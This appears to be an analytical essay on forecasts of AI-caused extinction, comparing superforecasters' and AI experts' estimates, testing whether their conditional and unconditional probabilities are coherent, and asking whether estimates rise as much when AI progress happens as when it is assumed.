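| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
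| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

If all the rows are about AI, the superforecasters' median for 2100 was 4.4 times as high when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the experts' was three times as high. The superforecasters' starting median is lower than the 0.38% usually quoted from the tournament because it leaves out about ten people who didn't answer the survey. Their median assuming AGI is only 2.6 times the 0.38% figure.

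Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' median but raised the experts' by only a sixth, leaving the experts' median 2.3 times the superforecasters'. Superforecasters may expect the harm to take longer, in which case the 2100 deadline exaggerates the gap between the groups.

Superforecasters still supported funding work on AI risk despite their median of 1%. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked everyone how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks.

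### Did the groups move closer together?

When told to assume AGI by 2070, the experts and superforecasters seem to have moved closer together in relative terms but further apart in absolute terms. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, while the difference between the medians grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5.

The ratio is the better measure for explaining the disagreement. If the groups had disagreed only about timing, the ratio would have fallen to one when both assumed AGI by 2070. It fell only from nine to six, which suggests that most of the disagreement was about danger.

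We can't answer that question from the gap in percentage points, because the gap grows whenever both groups raise their estimates by similar factors. If each group had multiplied its estimate by four, the gap would have widened to about 7 points while the ratio stayed at nine.

Percentage points are more useful than ratios for deciding what to do. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of AI extinction. With eight billion people alive, the measure would save 16 million lives in expectation at the experts' 2%, and 1.8 million at the superforecasters' 0.225%. Once AGI had arrived, it would save 48 million at the experts' 6% and 8 million at the superforecasters' 1%. The gap between the two groups would grow from about 14 million lives to 40 million, so their disagreement would matter more to a government that consulted both, even though the ratio between their estimates had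 shrunk.

Neither measure is enough by itself. A ratio of six could describe 0.0001% and 0.0006%, a difference that would hardly affect any decision. The ratio also depends on whether we count extinction or survival. A 6% chance of extinction is six times a 1% chance, but the corresponding chances of survival, 94% and 99%, have a ratio close to one.

### How much of the disagreement was about timing?

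The survey also asked for the chance that AGI or TAI would arrive by 2070. With those answers, the logarithmic method described earlier can split the disagreement between the groups into a part about timing and a part about danger. The "factor" in each row is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median.

| Condition | Chance by 2070: superforecasters, AI experts | Timing factor | Extinction by 2100 if it arrives: superforecasters, AI experts | Danger factor | Share due to timing |
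|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 13%, 20% | 1.5 | 1%, 6% | 6 | 19% |
| TAI | 3.75%, 15% | 4 | 1%, 3% | 3 | 56% |

The explanation for why superforecasters worry less than experts depends on what "arrival" means. Most of the disagreement is about danger if it means AGI, but slightly more than half is about timing if it means TAI, even though the same people answered both versions. The two groups held fairly similar views on whether cheap AI would replace human labor by 2070, but the experts thought record-breaking economic growth was four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

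These shares are rough. They combine medians from separate questions, and the forecaster with the median timeline may not have the median view of the danger. They also depend on treating the conditional answers as estimates of risk from AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* drew a stronger conclusion from the tournament itself, that the main dispute was over whether AGI would cause a catastrophe rather than whether it would arrive. The essay relied on a question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 75% chance by 2100 and AI experts 87%, though only five AI experts answered. But superforecasters gave it a 21% chance by 2050, higher than the 13% they later gave AGI by 2070 in the survey. They evidently thought that Bostrom might recognize a system as AGI decades before cheap AI could replace all human labor. Their answers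 to the Bostrom question therefore understate their doubts about the survey's more demanding kind of AGI.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, described a dispute in which timing played a larger part. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype like that which had ended in disappointment before. However, the groups gave very similar forecasts for AI's 2030 scores on three standard tests, including a mathematics test. McCluskey suggested that they might instead disagree about what high scores mean, because a system can do well on tests without having general intelligence.

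### Extinction from what?

All of this assumes that the tournament question and the conditional questions are about the same event. The tournament asked for the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The survey told forecasters to assume AGI by 2070 and then asked only about "human extinction", and Hadshar notes that it gave no further details. A forecaster who took the words literally would have counted extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

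The full report on the tournament describes the question differently. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, it reports a median of 0.38% for "AI-driven extinction", then 1% from superforecasters asked to "forecast again, conditional on AGI". Readers would naturally assume that both figures refer to extinction caused by AI. Hadshar, who wrote with the institute, quotes the question itself, which is better evidence of what forecasters saw than a summary.

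The difference matters because the forecasters had also estimated the risk of extinction from *any* cause. The medians for 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the conditional medians.

| If forecasters thought of | Superforecasters, before and after assuming AGI | Experts, before and after assuming AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.225% → 1% | 2% → 6% |
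| Extinction from any cause | 1% → 1% | 6% → 6% |

In the bottom row, superforecasters would have answered 1% both for the world as they expected it to be and for a world with AGI. They could still have thought AGI dangerous if they expected it to prevent as many extinctions as it causes, for instance by stopping a pandemic. But the claim that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their estimates when they assume AGI would be wrong.

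The bottom row may understate the effect of assuming AGI, because it compares different groups. Its "before" figures come from everyone who answered in the tournament, and the 6% isn't limited to AI experts, whereas its "after" figures come only from people who took the survey. The survey group's median estimates of AI risk were 0.225% and 2%, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave lower risks for AI tended to give lower risks for nuclear weapons and disease. The survey group's estimates of extinction from any cause were therefore probably below 1% and 6%. If they were lower in the same proportion as the AI estimates, they would have been about 0.6% and 4%. Assuming AGI would then have raised both by at least half, even on the literal reading.

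The experts' answer about TAI supports the same conclusion. If their usual figure for extinction from any cause had been 6%, their 3% would mean that an economic boom halves the danger. A few might believe that, since a richer world could protect itself better. More likely, the 23 AI experts had started from a lower figure, or many of them were thinking mainly about AI. An assumption about AGI in the previous sentence would encourage them to think that way.

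The exact match between the medians may also be partly a coincidence, since 1% is an obvious round number for a small risk. With 23 experts, the median is the middle answer, so one or two different answers could have moved it.

An analyst could settle much of this by comparing each person's conditional answer with the same person's tournament forecast for extinction from any cause. If most people gave the same number for both, the assumption had little effect on their forecasts. If the conditional number was usually higher, they thought AGI would add to the danger.

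On either reading, at least half of the superforecasters thought AGI very unlikely to wipe out humanity by 2100, even assuming it arrives. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 1% if they had AI in mind, and at most 1% if they had every cause in mind, because extinction caused by AI is part of extinction from any cause and a coherent forecaster can't give it a higher probability. Late timelines therefore can't be the only reason their estimates were so low. By the same argument, the experts' median for extinction caused by AI was at most 6%. The argument gives no lower limit for either group, so the sixfold gap between them could be larger or smaller for extinction caused by AI.

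This conclusion applies only to extinction. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and AI experts gave 12%. Hadshar reports no conditional version of that question. A superforecaster who answered 1% for extinction might have given a much higher figure for a disaster that left most people alive.

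## Do people's conditional and unconditional answers fit together?

Dividing a total risk by a chance of arrival works only if a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability. Splitting a disagreement into timing and danger also requires coherence. If answers are incoherent, doubts about timing can look like doubts about danger, or the reverse.

### Three tests

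The first test rearranges the law of total probability. Anyone who states a total, a chance of arrival and a conditional risk has also committed to a fourth number:

P(catastrophe | no arrival) = [P(catastrophe) − P(arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival)] / P(no arrival)

The implied risk without arrival has to lie between 0% and 100%. Ben, the skeptic with a 0.2% total risk and a 50% chance of arrival, passes with his conditional answer of 0.4%, which implies a 0% risk without arrival. If he had said 2%, arrival alone would contribute 1%, more than his 0.2% total, and his implied risk without arrival would be −1.6%.

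The second test is that a narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it. The third test is that the risk by a later date can't be lower than the risk by an earlier one, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100.

Assuming that advanced AI arrives need not raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and how likely it would be if economic growth passed the tournament's threshold for transformative AI by 2070. Ten gave a higher risk on that assumption, eight gave a lower one and four gave the same, and all 22 forecasters could be coherent.

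### The AI Impacts answers

In 2023, AI Impacts asked three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, one of which was limited to the next hundred years. Probabilities for that question should be no higher than for the same question without a deadline. The results were consistent with this, as the median was the same and the mean was slightly lower.

A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The answers fail this test, because the median for the version of the question about human inability to control AI was 10%, double the median for AI advances in general.

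No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both versions. The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of those asked about AI in general gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about loss of control. People favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% crosses one half. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten.

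But the same thing had happened in 2022, with the same two medians. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) suggested the same explanation, that different people had answered and that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts also raised the possibility of the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge an event by how well it matches a familiar picture. This can make a specific story seem more likely than the general category it belongs to.

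Professional forecasters have made this mistake, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a 1982 forecasting conference, some participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first group's. Rounding probably explains why the AI Impacts median doubled, and a real effect of the wording may explain why it rose in both years.

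The reversal also complicates an inference in AI Impacts' FAQ. Grace argues that if a group gives at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years, it must give at least that chance of catastrophe at any time, so the answers to all three versions of the question support a median of at least 5% for the general risk. By the same logic, a 10% median for loss of control implies a median of at least 10% for AI in general, but the people asked about AI in general gave a median of 5%. The FAQ acknowledges that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across framings.

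### A lower risk after assuming HLMI

In the second AI Impacts puzzle, respondents who assumed that HLMI would exist gave the worst outcome a mean probability of 9%, while the mean answer to the general extinction question, which has no such condition, was 16.2%.

Suppose one person held both averages and thought HLMI 90% likely to exist at some point. HLMI would contribute 8.1 percentage points to the total of 16.2%. The other 8.1 would have to come from the 10% of cases in which HLMI never exists, so catastrophe in those cases would have to be 81% likely. If the person thought HLMI more than about 92% likely, even certain catastrophe in the remaining cases would not bring the total to 16.2%.

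Such a view is coherent if weaker AI might wipe out humanity before HLMI arrives, because assuming that HLMI will exist then rules out those catastrophes and lowers the risk. But few researchers can think that a world without HLMI is almost certainly doomed.

Random assignment can't explain this gap, because everyone was asked the conditional question, including those who later answered the general one. Rounding can't explain it either. The median was 5% on both questions, and the difference is among people with higher estimates. On the general question, 47% gave at least 10%, compared with 38% on the conditional one.

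The two questions describe different outcomes, which could explain the whole gap. A respondent might give "extremely bad" less probability than extinction or permanent disempowerment, although it sounds broader, because the conditional question asks about the *overall* impact of HLMI. They might consider a comfortable but powerless humanity only "on balance bad". That category had a mean of 18%, and the two questions would agree if 7.2 of those 18 points stood for permanent disempowerment.

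Partition dependence probably contributes as well, and the public data aren't enough to separate the two explanations. An analyst could at least count the people whose conditional answer was lower than their general one, and check whether they had assigned a high probability to "on balance bad".

Until someone does, we can't infer anything about timelines by subtracting one of these averages from the other. The difference has the wrong sign for a group that thinks HLMI is the main danger.

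### The tournament answers

The medians Hadshar reports from the 2022 tournament and its follow-up survey pass the first test under both definitions of advanced AI. In the table, total risk means extinction caused by AI by 2100, and we assume that forecasters had AI in mind when they answered the conditional question.

| Arrival by 2070 | Chance of arrival × conditional risk | Total risk | Upper bound on conditional risk | Implied risk without arrival by 2070 |
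|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, superforecasters | 13% × 1% = 0.13% | 0.225% | 1.7% | 0.11% |
| AGI, AI experts | 20% × 6% = 1.2% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| TAI, superforecasters | 3.75% × 1% = 0.04% | 0.225% | 6% | 0.19% |
| TAI, AI experts | 15% × 3% = 0.45% | 2% | 13% | 1.8% |

If forecasters instead counted extinction from any cause, AI would account for less of their conditional answer, and they would pass more easily.

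Every value in the last column is possible. For superforecasters, TAI by 2070 accounts for only a sixth of their total risk, so the other five sixths would come from worlds without an AI-era boom by then. That makes sense if they expected dangerous AI to arrive after 2070, or to kill everyone before the economy took off, but less sense if they thought of TAI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

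The result also depends on how analysts obtain the chance of arrival. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* took superforecasters' tournament forecasts of factors that affect AI progress and put them into a model by the research group Epoch. The model gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, whereas superforecasters asked directly had said 3.75%. Multiplying 53% by their conditional risk of 1% gives 0.53%, more than twice their stated total. This doesn't prove that their forecasts were incoherent, because they never endorsed the model, and its definition of TAI is human-level performance on a transformative task, with no requirement for record growth. But their forecasts of those factors are hard to reconcile with their direct forecast of TAI without rejecting the model.

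### What medians can hide

A group's medians can fail the first test even when every member passes it. In this example, nobody sees any risk without AGI, so each person's estimate of the total risk equals their estimate of the chance that AGI arrives times their estimate of the risk if it does.

| | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
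| Second person | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Third person | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 0.8% |

The median chance of arrival multiplied by the median conditional risk is 5%, far above the median total of 0.8%. The first two medians come from the third person and the last comes from the first person, so the bottom row doesn't describe any one person.

The medians can also pass when most members fail. Suppose three people all give a total of 2%. One says 90% for arrival and 10% for conditional risk, another says 10% and 90%, and the last says 10% and 10%. The first two are incoherent because their products are 9%, which is more than their 2% totals. The medians are 10%, 10% and 2%, which pass because the product is only 1%. The tournament medians could come from a similar mixture of answers.

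*Roots of Disagreement* contains a real example of medians that don't add up to 100%. Participants gave probabilities for when, in the next thousand years, AI would first cause something terrible: before 2100, in the following century, later, or never. "Something terrible" covered extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The skeptics' medians were 7.6%, 12%, 20% and 70%, a total of 109.6%, although each person's own answers could have added up to 100%.

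How the risk is calculated affects one of the study's main findings. Rosenberg and colleagues put the thousand-year risk at 30% for skeptics and 40% for the concerned group by subtracting each group's median for "never" from 100%. Adding the medians for the three periods instead gives 39.6% for skeptics and 39% for the concerned group, which reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to 0.6.

The other two tests are more reliable for groups. If everyone gives a later date at least as high a probability as an earlier one, the group's median for the later date must also be at least as high. So if medians from the same people fail either test, at least one of those people must have given incoherent answers.

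That happened in the follow-up survey, which asked for the chance of TAI by 2070 and the chance that growth would pass the same threshold by 2100. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was about 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, while the AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100.

With 23 experts, at least 12 must have given 15% or more for 2070, and at least 12 must have given 5% or less for 2100. If the same 23 answered both questions, at least one person, and possibly many more, gave both answers. The most likely reason is that the 2070 question mentioned transformative AI while the 2100 question asked only about growth, so experts may have thought about AI when answering the first and economic history when answering the second.

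The mistake affects how much of the gap between the two groups timing explains. Under the TAI definition, timing accounts for 56% of their disagreement if we use the 2070 answers, but only 32% if we use the 2100 answers (5% and 3%) instead. Timing may therefore seem important under that definition largely because of a word in the question.

### Checking each person's answers

Appendix 6 of *Roots of Disagreement* describes a consistency check that comparing medians can't replace. The study, which ran in April and May 2023, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. For each of several possible events, such as rapid economic growth, participants gave their probabilities of an AI catastrophe, of the event, and of a catastrophe if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the implied probability of a catastrophe if the event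 did not happen.

When the implied probability was negative, the team asked the participant to revise. They dropped the set if the person declined or if the new numbers were still incoherent, which happened in 6 of 647 sets. They dropped another seven in which the implied probability was exactly 0% or 100%. Those answers were coherent, but it was hard to believe that anyone thought the absence of, say, an economic boom would make an AI catastrophe impossible. In all, the team removed 13 sets, or 2%.

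The 2% counts only what was left after people had corrected their mistakes, so it doesn't show that forecasters are coherent 98% of the time. The appendix doesn't give the number of sets that the team first sent back. These participants were also unusually committed. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project.

The test is also easy to pass by luck, as the team acknowledges. Given someone's estimates of an event's probability and the risk if it happens, their total risk estimate passes if it falls within a range as wide as the probability that the event doesn't happen. For an event with a 50% chance, half of all possible totals pass. For one with a 2% chance, which was the skeptics' median for rapid growth, 98% do. A skeptic who gave rapid growth a 2% chance and put the total risk at 0.1% could name any conditional risk up to 5% and still pass. The test is therefore weakest for people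 who consider the condition very unlikely, whose conditional answers are also the most informative.

### How people judge "A given B"

In *On the Provenance of Judgments of Conditional Probability* (2009), Jiaying Zhao, Anuj Shah and Daniel Osherson tested whether people reach a conditional answer by dividing one probability by another, as in the ratio definition of conditional probability. They briefly showed people scenes made up of various shapes and asked for several probabilities, including conditional ones. Ratios calculated from people's other estimates predicted their direct conditional estimates poorly and were further from the true proportions than the direct estimates were.

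A second experiment suggested that people use a simpler method, considering only the cases in which B is true and comparing those that include A with those that don't. For AI, that would mean picturing worlds with AGI and weighing the ones that end in catastrophe against the ones that don't, without asking how likely AGI is.

This supports asking the conditional question directly. It also means that when a direct answer conflicts with a calculated one, the direct answer isn't necessarily wrong. But the participants had just seen the shapes, which had definite proportions, whereas nobody has seen a sample of worlds with AGI.

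Another problem is that people sometimes give the probability of "A *and* B" when asked for "A *given* B". In *How People Interpret Conditionals* (2011), Andrew Fugard and colleagues showed people the six sides of a die and asked how sure they were that a statement such as "if it is a circle, it is blue" would be true of the side that landed face up. At first, only about 40% of participants answered with the conditional probability, and many others gave the probability that both parts of the statement were true. By the end of 71 rounds, nearly 80% were giving the conditional probability, and most of those who switched had started with the "and" probability.

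Survey respondents answer only once. Some may answer the conditional question with the chance that AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe. The wording "Assume that AGI has arisen" is clearer than an "if" statement, so this error should be rarer, but it would badly distort the results. Nadia thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving by 2100 and would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If she made this error, she would answer 0.2%, and an analyst would think she considered AGI nearly harmless. Her answers would still pass every coherence test, because 1% of 0.2% is far below her total probability of catastrophe.

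The format of the AI Impacts question helps respondents notice if they are giving the chance of "HLMI and an extremely good outcome" instead of the chance of an extremely good outcome given HLMI. The five answers must total 100%, but someone who made this error for every outcome would reach only the chance that HLMI exists, leaving some probability over. The tournament's follow-up question asked for a single number, so it had no such check. Asking for the chance of survival as well, and requiring the two to total 100%, would be a simple improvement.

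### Correct, discard or return?

Suppose a respondent, Omar, gives a total risk of 1%, a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives, and a 50% risk if it does. The last two answers imply a total risk of at least 5%, so at least one of his three answers has to change.

An analyst could correct the numbers automatically by finding the nearest coherent set. An argument that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller error whatever happens. A common measure of error adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives 5% to extinction caused by AI and 10% to extinction caused by loss of control over AI. Changing both figures to 7.5% reduces the error from 0.0125 to 0.01125 if neither event occurs. It also reduces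 the error if both occur, or if AI causes extinction in some other way.

The guaranteed gain can be tiny, but studies of real forecasts have found useful gains. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Guanchun Wang and colleagues used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Making the estimates coherent and giving more weight to people whose original estimates were more coherent improved the combined forecast. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

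So coherence predicts accuracy to some extent, at least on questions whose answers researchers can check. This may be because coherent people know more or take more care. Neither study shows that coherence identifies the better forecasts of AI risk. Ruth puts the conditional risk at 20% and Daniel puts it at 1.1%, yet both are perfectly coherent.

Automatic correction is also a poor way to find out why someone is a skeptic. Omar's answers would fit together if his total were 5%, if his chance of arrival were 2%, or if his conditional risk were 10%. The first change would make him much more worried than he said he was. The second would make timing a bigger reason for his low total, and the third would make danger a bigger one. A method that minimises the squared changes in percentage points would choose a total of roughly 4.2%, a chance of arrival of 8.4% and a conditional risk of 49.7%. It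 quadruples his total but barely changes his conditional risk, because a change of a few percentage points can multiply a small probability several times. On a logarithmic scale, each of the three single repairs is a fivefold change, so there is no reason to prefer one over another.

Discarding incoherent answers is reasonable when the respondent has plainly misread the question. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts excluded some answers in which the probability of a milestone fell as the date got later, and some from people who seemed to have split 100% among the dates. But discarding incoherent answers can bias a study of skeptics. Among people who give the same total and the same chance of arrival, those who fail the first test give the highest conditional answers, so removing them would make the remaining group look less worried about AGI itself.

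Returning the answers, as Rosenberg's team did, lets Omar decide which number he got wrong. He might just change whichever number is easiest to change, so researchers should keep his original answers and ask for a reason. They could also show every respondent the fourth number, whether or not it is impossible. If Nadia had mistakenly answered 0.2%, she would learn that her answers imply that catastrophe by 2100 is as likely without AGI as with it, and could see that she doesn't believe this.

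## Do estimates rise as much when progress happens as when it is assumed?

People who give a conditional answer are partly predicting how their own views would change. When Nadia says that catastrophe would be 20% likely if AGI arrived, she implies that learning of its arrival would make her about as worried as Helen. Coherence tests can't show whether it would, because they only compare answers given at the same time. To find out, researchers have to ask the question again after the event, or study smaller events that have already happened.

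### Experts on slow and rapid progress

The largest recent set of answers about assumed progress comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was the survey mentioned earlier that asked about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. In its slow scenario, AI is still only an assistant in 2030, while in its rapid one AI at least matches the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. An early version of the rapid scenario had AI writing Pulitzer-worthy novels and finishing years of research in days or weeks.

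The table adds the experts' estimates with no scenario assumed, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Nothing assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from the slow scenario to the rapid one, which holds for both 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. The larger gap in 2030 makes sense because AI that is still only an assistant then has had little chance to kill a tenth of humanity, but it could become far more capable over the following seventy years. Slow progress to 2030 therefore doesn't mean that advanced AI never arrives.

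If progress turns out to be rapid, experts will move up from the middle row. Their answers suggest that their estimate for 2100 should then double, from 5% to 10%.

In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The institute also calculated the share of each expert's total catastrophic risk that came from AI, and the median was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. Experts with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

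That argument suggests that some of the increase may be relabelling, since a war or pandemic that would have happened anyway might count as "AI-related" in a world full of advanced AI. But relabelling wouldn't change the total risk from all causes, and the median estimate of that risk by 2100 was 10% with nothing assumed and 15% under rapid progress. So most experts probably did think rapid progress would add to the danger.

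Superforecasters are the closest recent equivalent of the 2022 tournament's skeptics, but the institute's written summary gives the scenario medians only for experts. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, to a much milder outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Someone can expect an event on that scale and still think a global catastrophe very unlikely, so these figures don't show whether superforecasters would have reacted to the rapid scenario as strongly as experts did.

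### Why the two answers should match

The standard theory of how to revise probabilities, Bayesian updating, links what people suppose now to what they should believe later:

P(catastrophe), after learning of arrival = P(catastrophe | arrival), before learning of it

The equation holds if the person becomes certain that advanced AI has arrived and learns nothing else relevant. It applies only to the evidential reading of "assume". Someone who plans to violate the equation can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

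When advanced AI arrived, Nadia would also learn who controlled the system and how it behaved. Suppose she thinks this news is equally likely to be reassuring, which would put her estimate at 5%, or alarming, which would put it at 35%. Her conditional answer is the average, 20%, even though she is certain she will end up at one of the other two figures. So her later answer can differ from her earlier one without either being a mistake.

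Such surprises should roughly cancel out over many unrelated events, but not across people watching the same event. If AGI arrived and proved easy to control, a thousand forecasters could all end up well below their conditional answers, and that would be no better evidence of a flaw in their reasoning than if a single forecaster had done so.

### Supposing moves people less than learning

Psychologists can avoid this problem by controlling exactly what people learn. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) compared learning something with supposing it in three experiments on Princeton students.

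In the first, 40 students looked through five decks of 20 cards, at about half a second per card. Every card showed a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. After each deck, the student drew a card without seeing its face. Half the students then saw one part of the card, such as the dog, and estimated the chance that the square was green. The other half estimated the same chance *supposing* that the card showed a dog.

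The average estimates were almost identical, at 50% and 49%. But students who had seen part of the card gave estimates closer to the true proportions, with an average error of 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for those who had only supposed it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different decks and 40 new students, the average errors were 13 and 21 points.

The third experiment is closer to forecasting, because it concerned events that happen only once. Sixty students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a particular swing state in the 1992 US presidential election. A third first watched the experimenter look up Clinton's result in another state. Another third supposed that result, and the rest heard nothing about a second state.

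| What students knew about another state | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Supposed that Clinton got the same result there | 53% |
| Learned that Clinton got the same result there | 64% |

Learning the result raised estimates by 13 percentage points, while only supposing it raised them by 2, which could easily be chance. The students who learned a result were also more accurate, while those who supposed it did no better on average than someone who answered 50% every time.

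Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may lack the imagination to work out what they would think if they truly believed what they are asked to suppose. They ask readers to consider lions roaming their neighbourhood. Few people could say in advance how discovering this would change their other beliefs.

AGI is at least as hard to imagine as the lions, so a skeptic's conditional answer may be too close to their unconditional one. Ben's answer rises only from 0.2% to 0.4% when he assumes arrival. He may be underestimating how worried he would be once AGI arrived. If so, some of his apparent confidence in its safety comes from failing to imagine it.

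The evidence for this is limited because the samples were small and the students answered quickly, with little at stake. Experts who write out their reasons for a forecast have more opportunity to think through an assumption. The panel's experts clearly reacted to the rapid scenario, but nobody can tell from their answers whether they reacted enough.

AI systems that make forecasts could soon provide a larger test. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of risk estimates from four leading AI models. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. Each model also predicted how the best AI would score on an index of capabilities six months later, then re-estimated the risk assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This assumption multiplied the estimates by 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

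The dashboard updates every week, so the institute can check whether reaching a high score raises the estimates as much as assuming one did. It would have to keep asking the same models, because the dashboard uses the highest-scoring models available, and the progress that fulfils the condition could also change which models those are. The forecasters may also be less reliable on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

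### A capability that arrived years early

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. AI has already reached that level. Twenty-two leading generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

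Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The question had assumed a result in the first quarter of 2026, almost a year later.

The experts' surprise is consistent with their estimates. A baseline risk of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5% are coherent only if the assumed result has at most a 20% chance of happening (0.3 divided by 1.5). This limit comes from rearranging the earlier upper bound.

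By their own reasoning, the experts should have raised their baseline about fivefold when they heard about o3. The institute's summary of the study shows that the condition came true much earlier than people had expected, but it reports no second round of estimates, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the news changed the experts' estimates of the risk.

Even a second survey would need careful interpretation, because the experts thought safeguards could remove most of the extra danger. Their median estimate was 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. If governments and companies introduced such measures around the time AI passed the virology test, an expert could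 have stayed near 0.3% without contradicting their earlier answers.

An expert might also decide that passing the test is weaker evidence of danger than they had assumed. Someone asked to imagine AI that beats virologists might picture a system that could guide a beginner through making a virus. When a real model passes, they might notice that answering questions about experiments isn't the same as helping a beginner carry them out. They would have a good reason not to raise their estimate to 1.5%, but their original 1.5% would have been about a more dangerous system than the question described. A second survey could separate these explanations by asking what safeguards the expert thinks are in place and what they think the test measures.

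### Researchers' answers as their dates moved

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022 and 2023, during a period of rapid progress that included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2059 to 2047, so the wait from the survey date fell from 37 years to 24.

Researchers' conditional answers didn't rise. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers automatically become more worried about HLMI as it gets closer. Perhaps the new chatbots seemed easier to control than researchers had expected, and this offset any worry about having less time to prepare.

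A change in who answered could also explain the lower mean, since nearly four times as many people took the 2023 survey. In 2022, 9% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance, and their answers contributed at least 4.5 percentage points to that year's mean of 14%. A sample with fewer such people would have a much lower mean even if nobody had changed their mind.

In the December 2024 survey, the date for HLMI moved another five years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2116 to 2098, according to Portfolio. The median for the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment doubled, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general question gave at least a 10% chance, just short of the half needed to make the median 10%. In 2024, 51% did across all three versions of the question. The mean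 for the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

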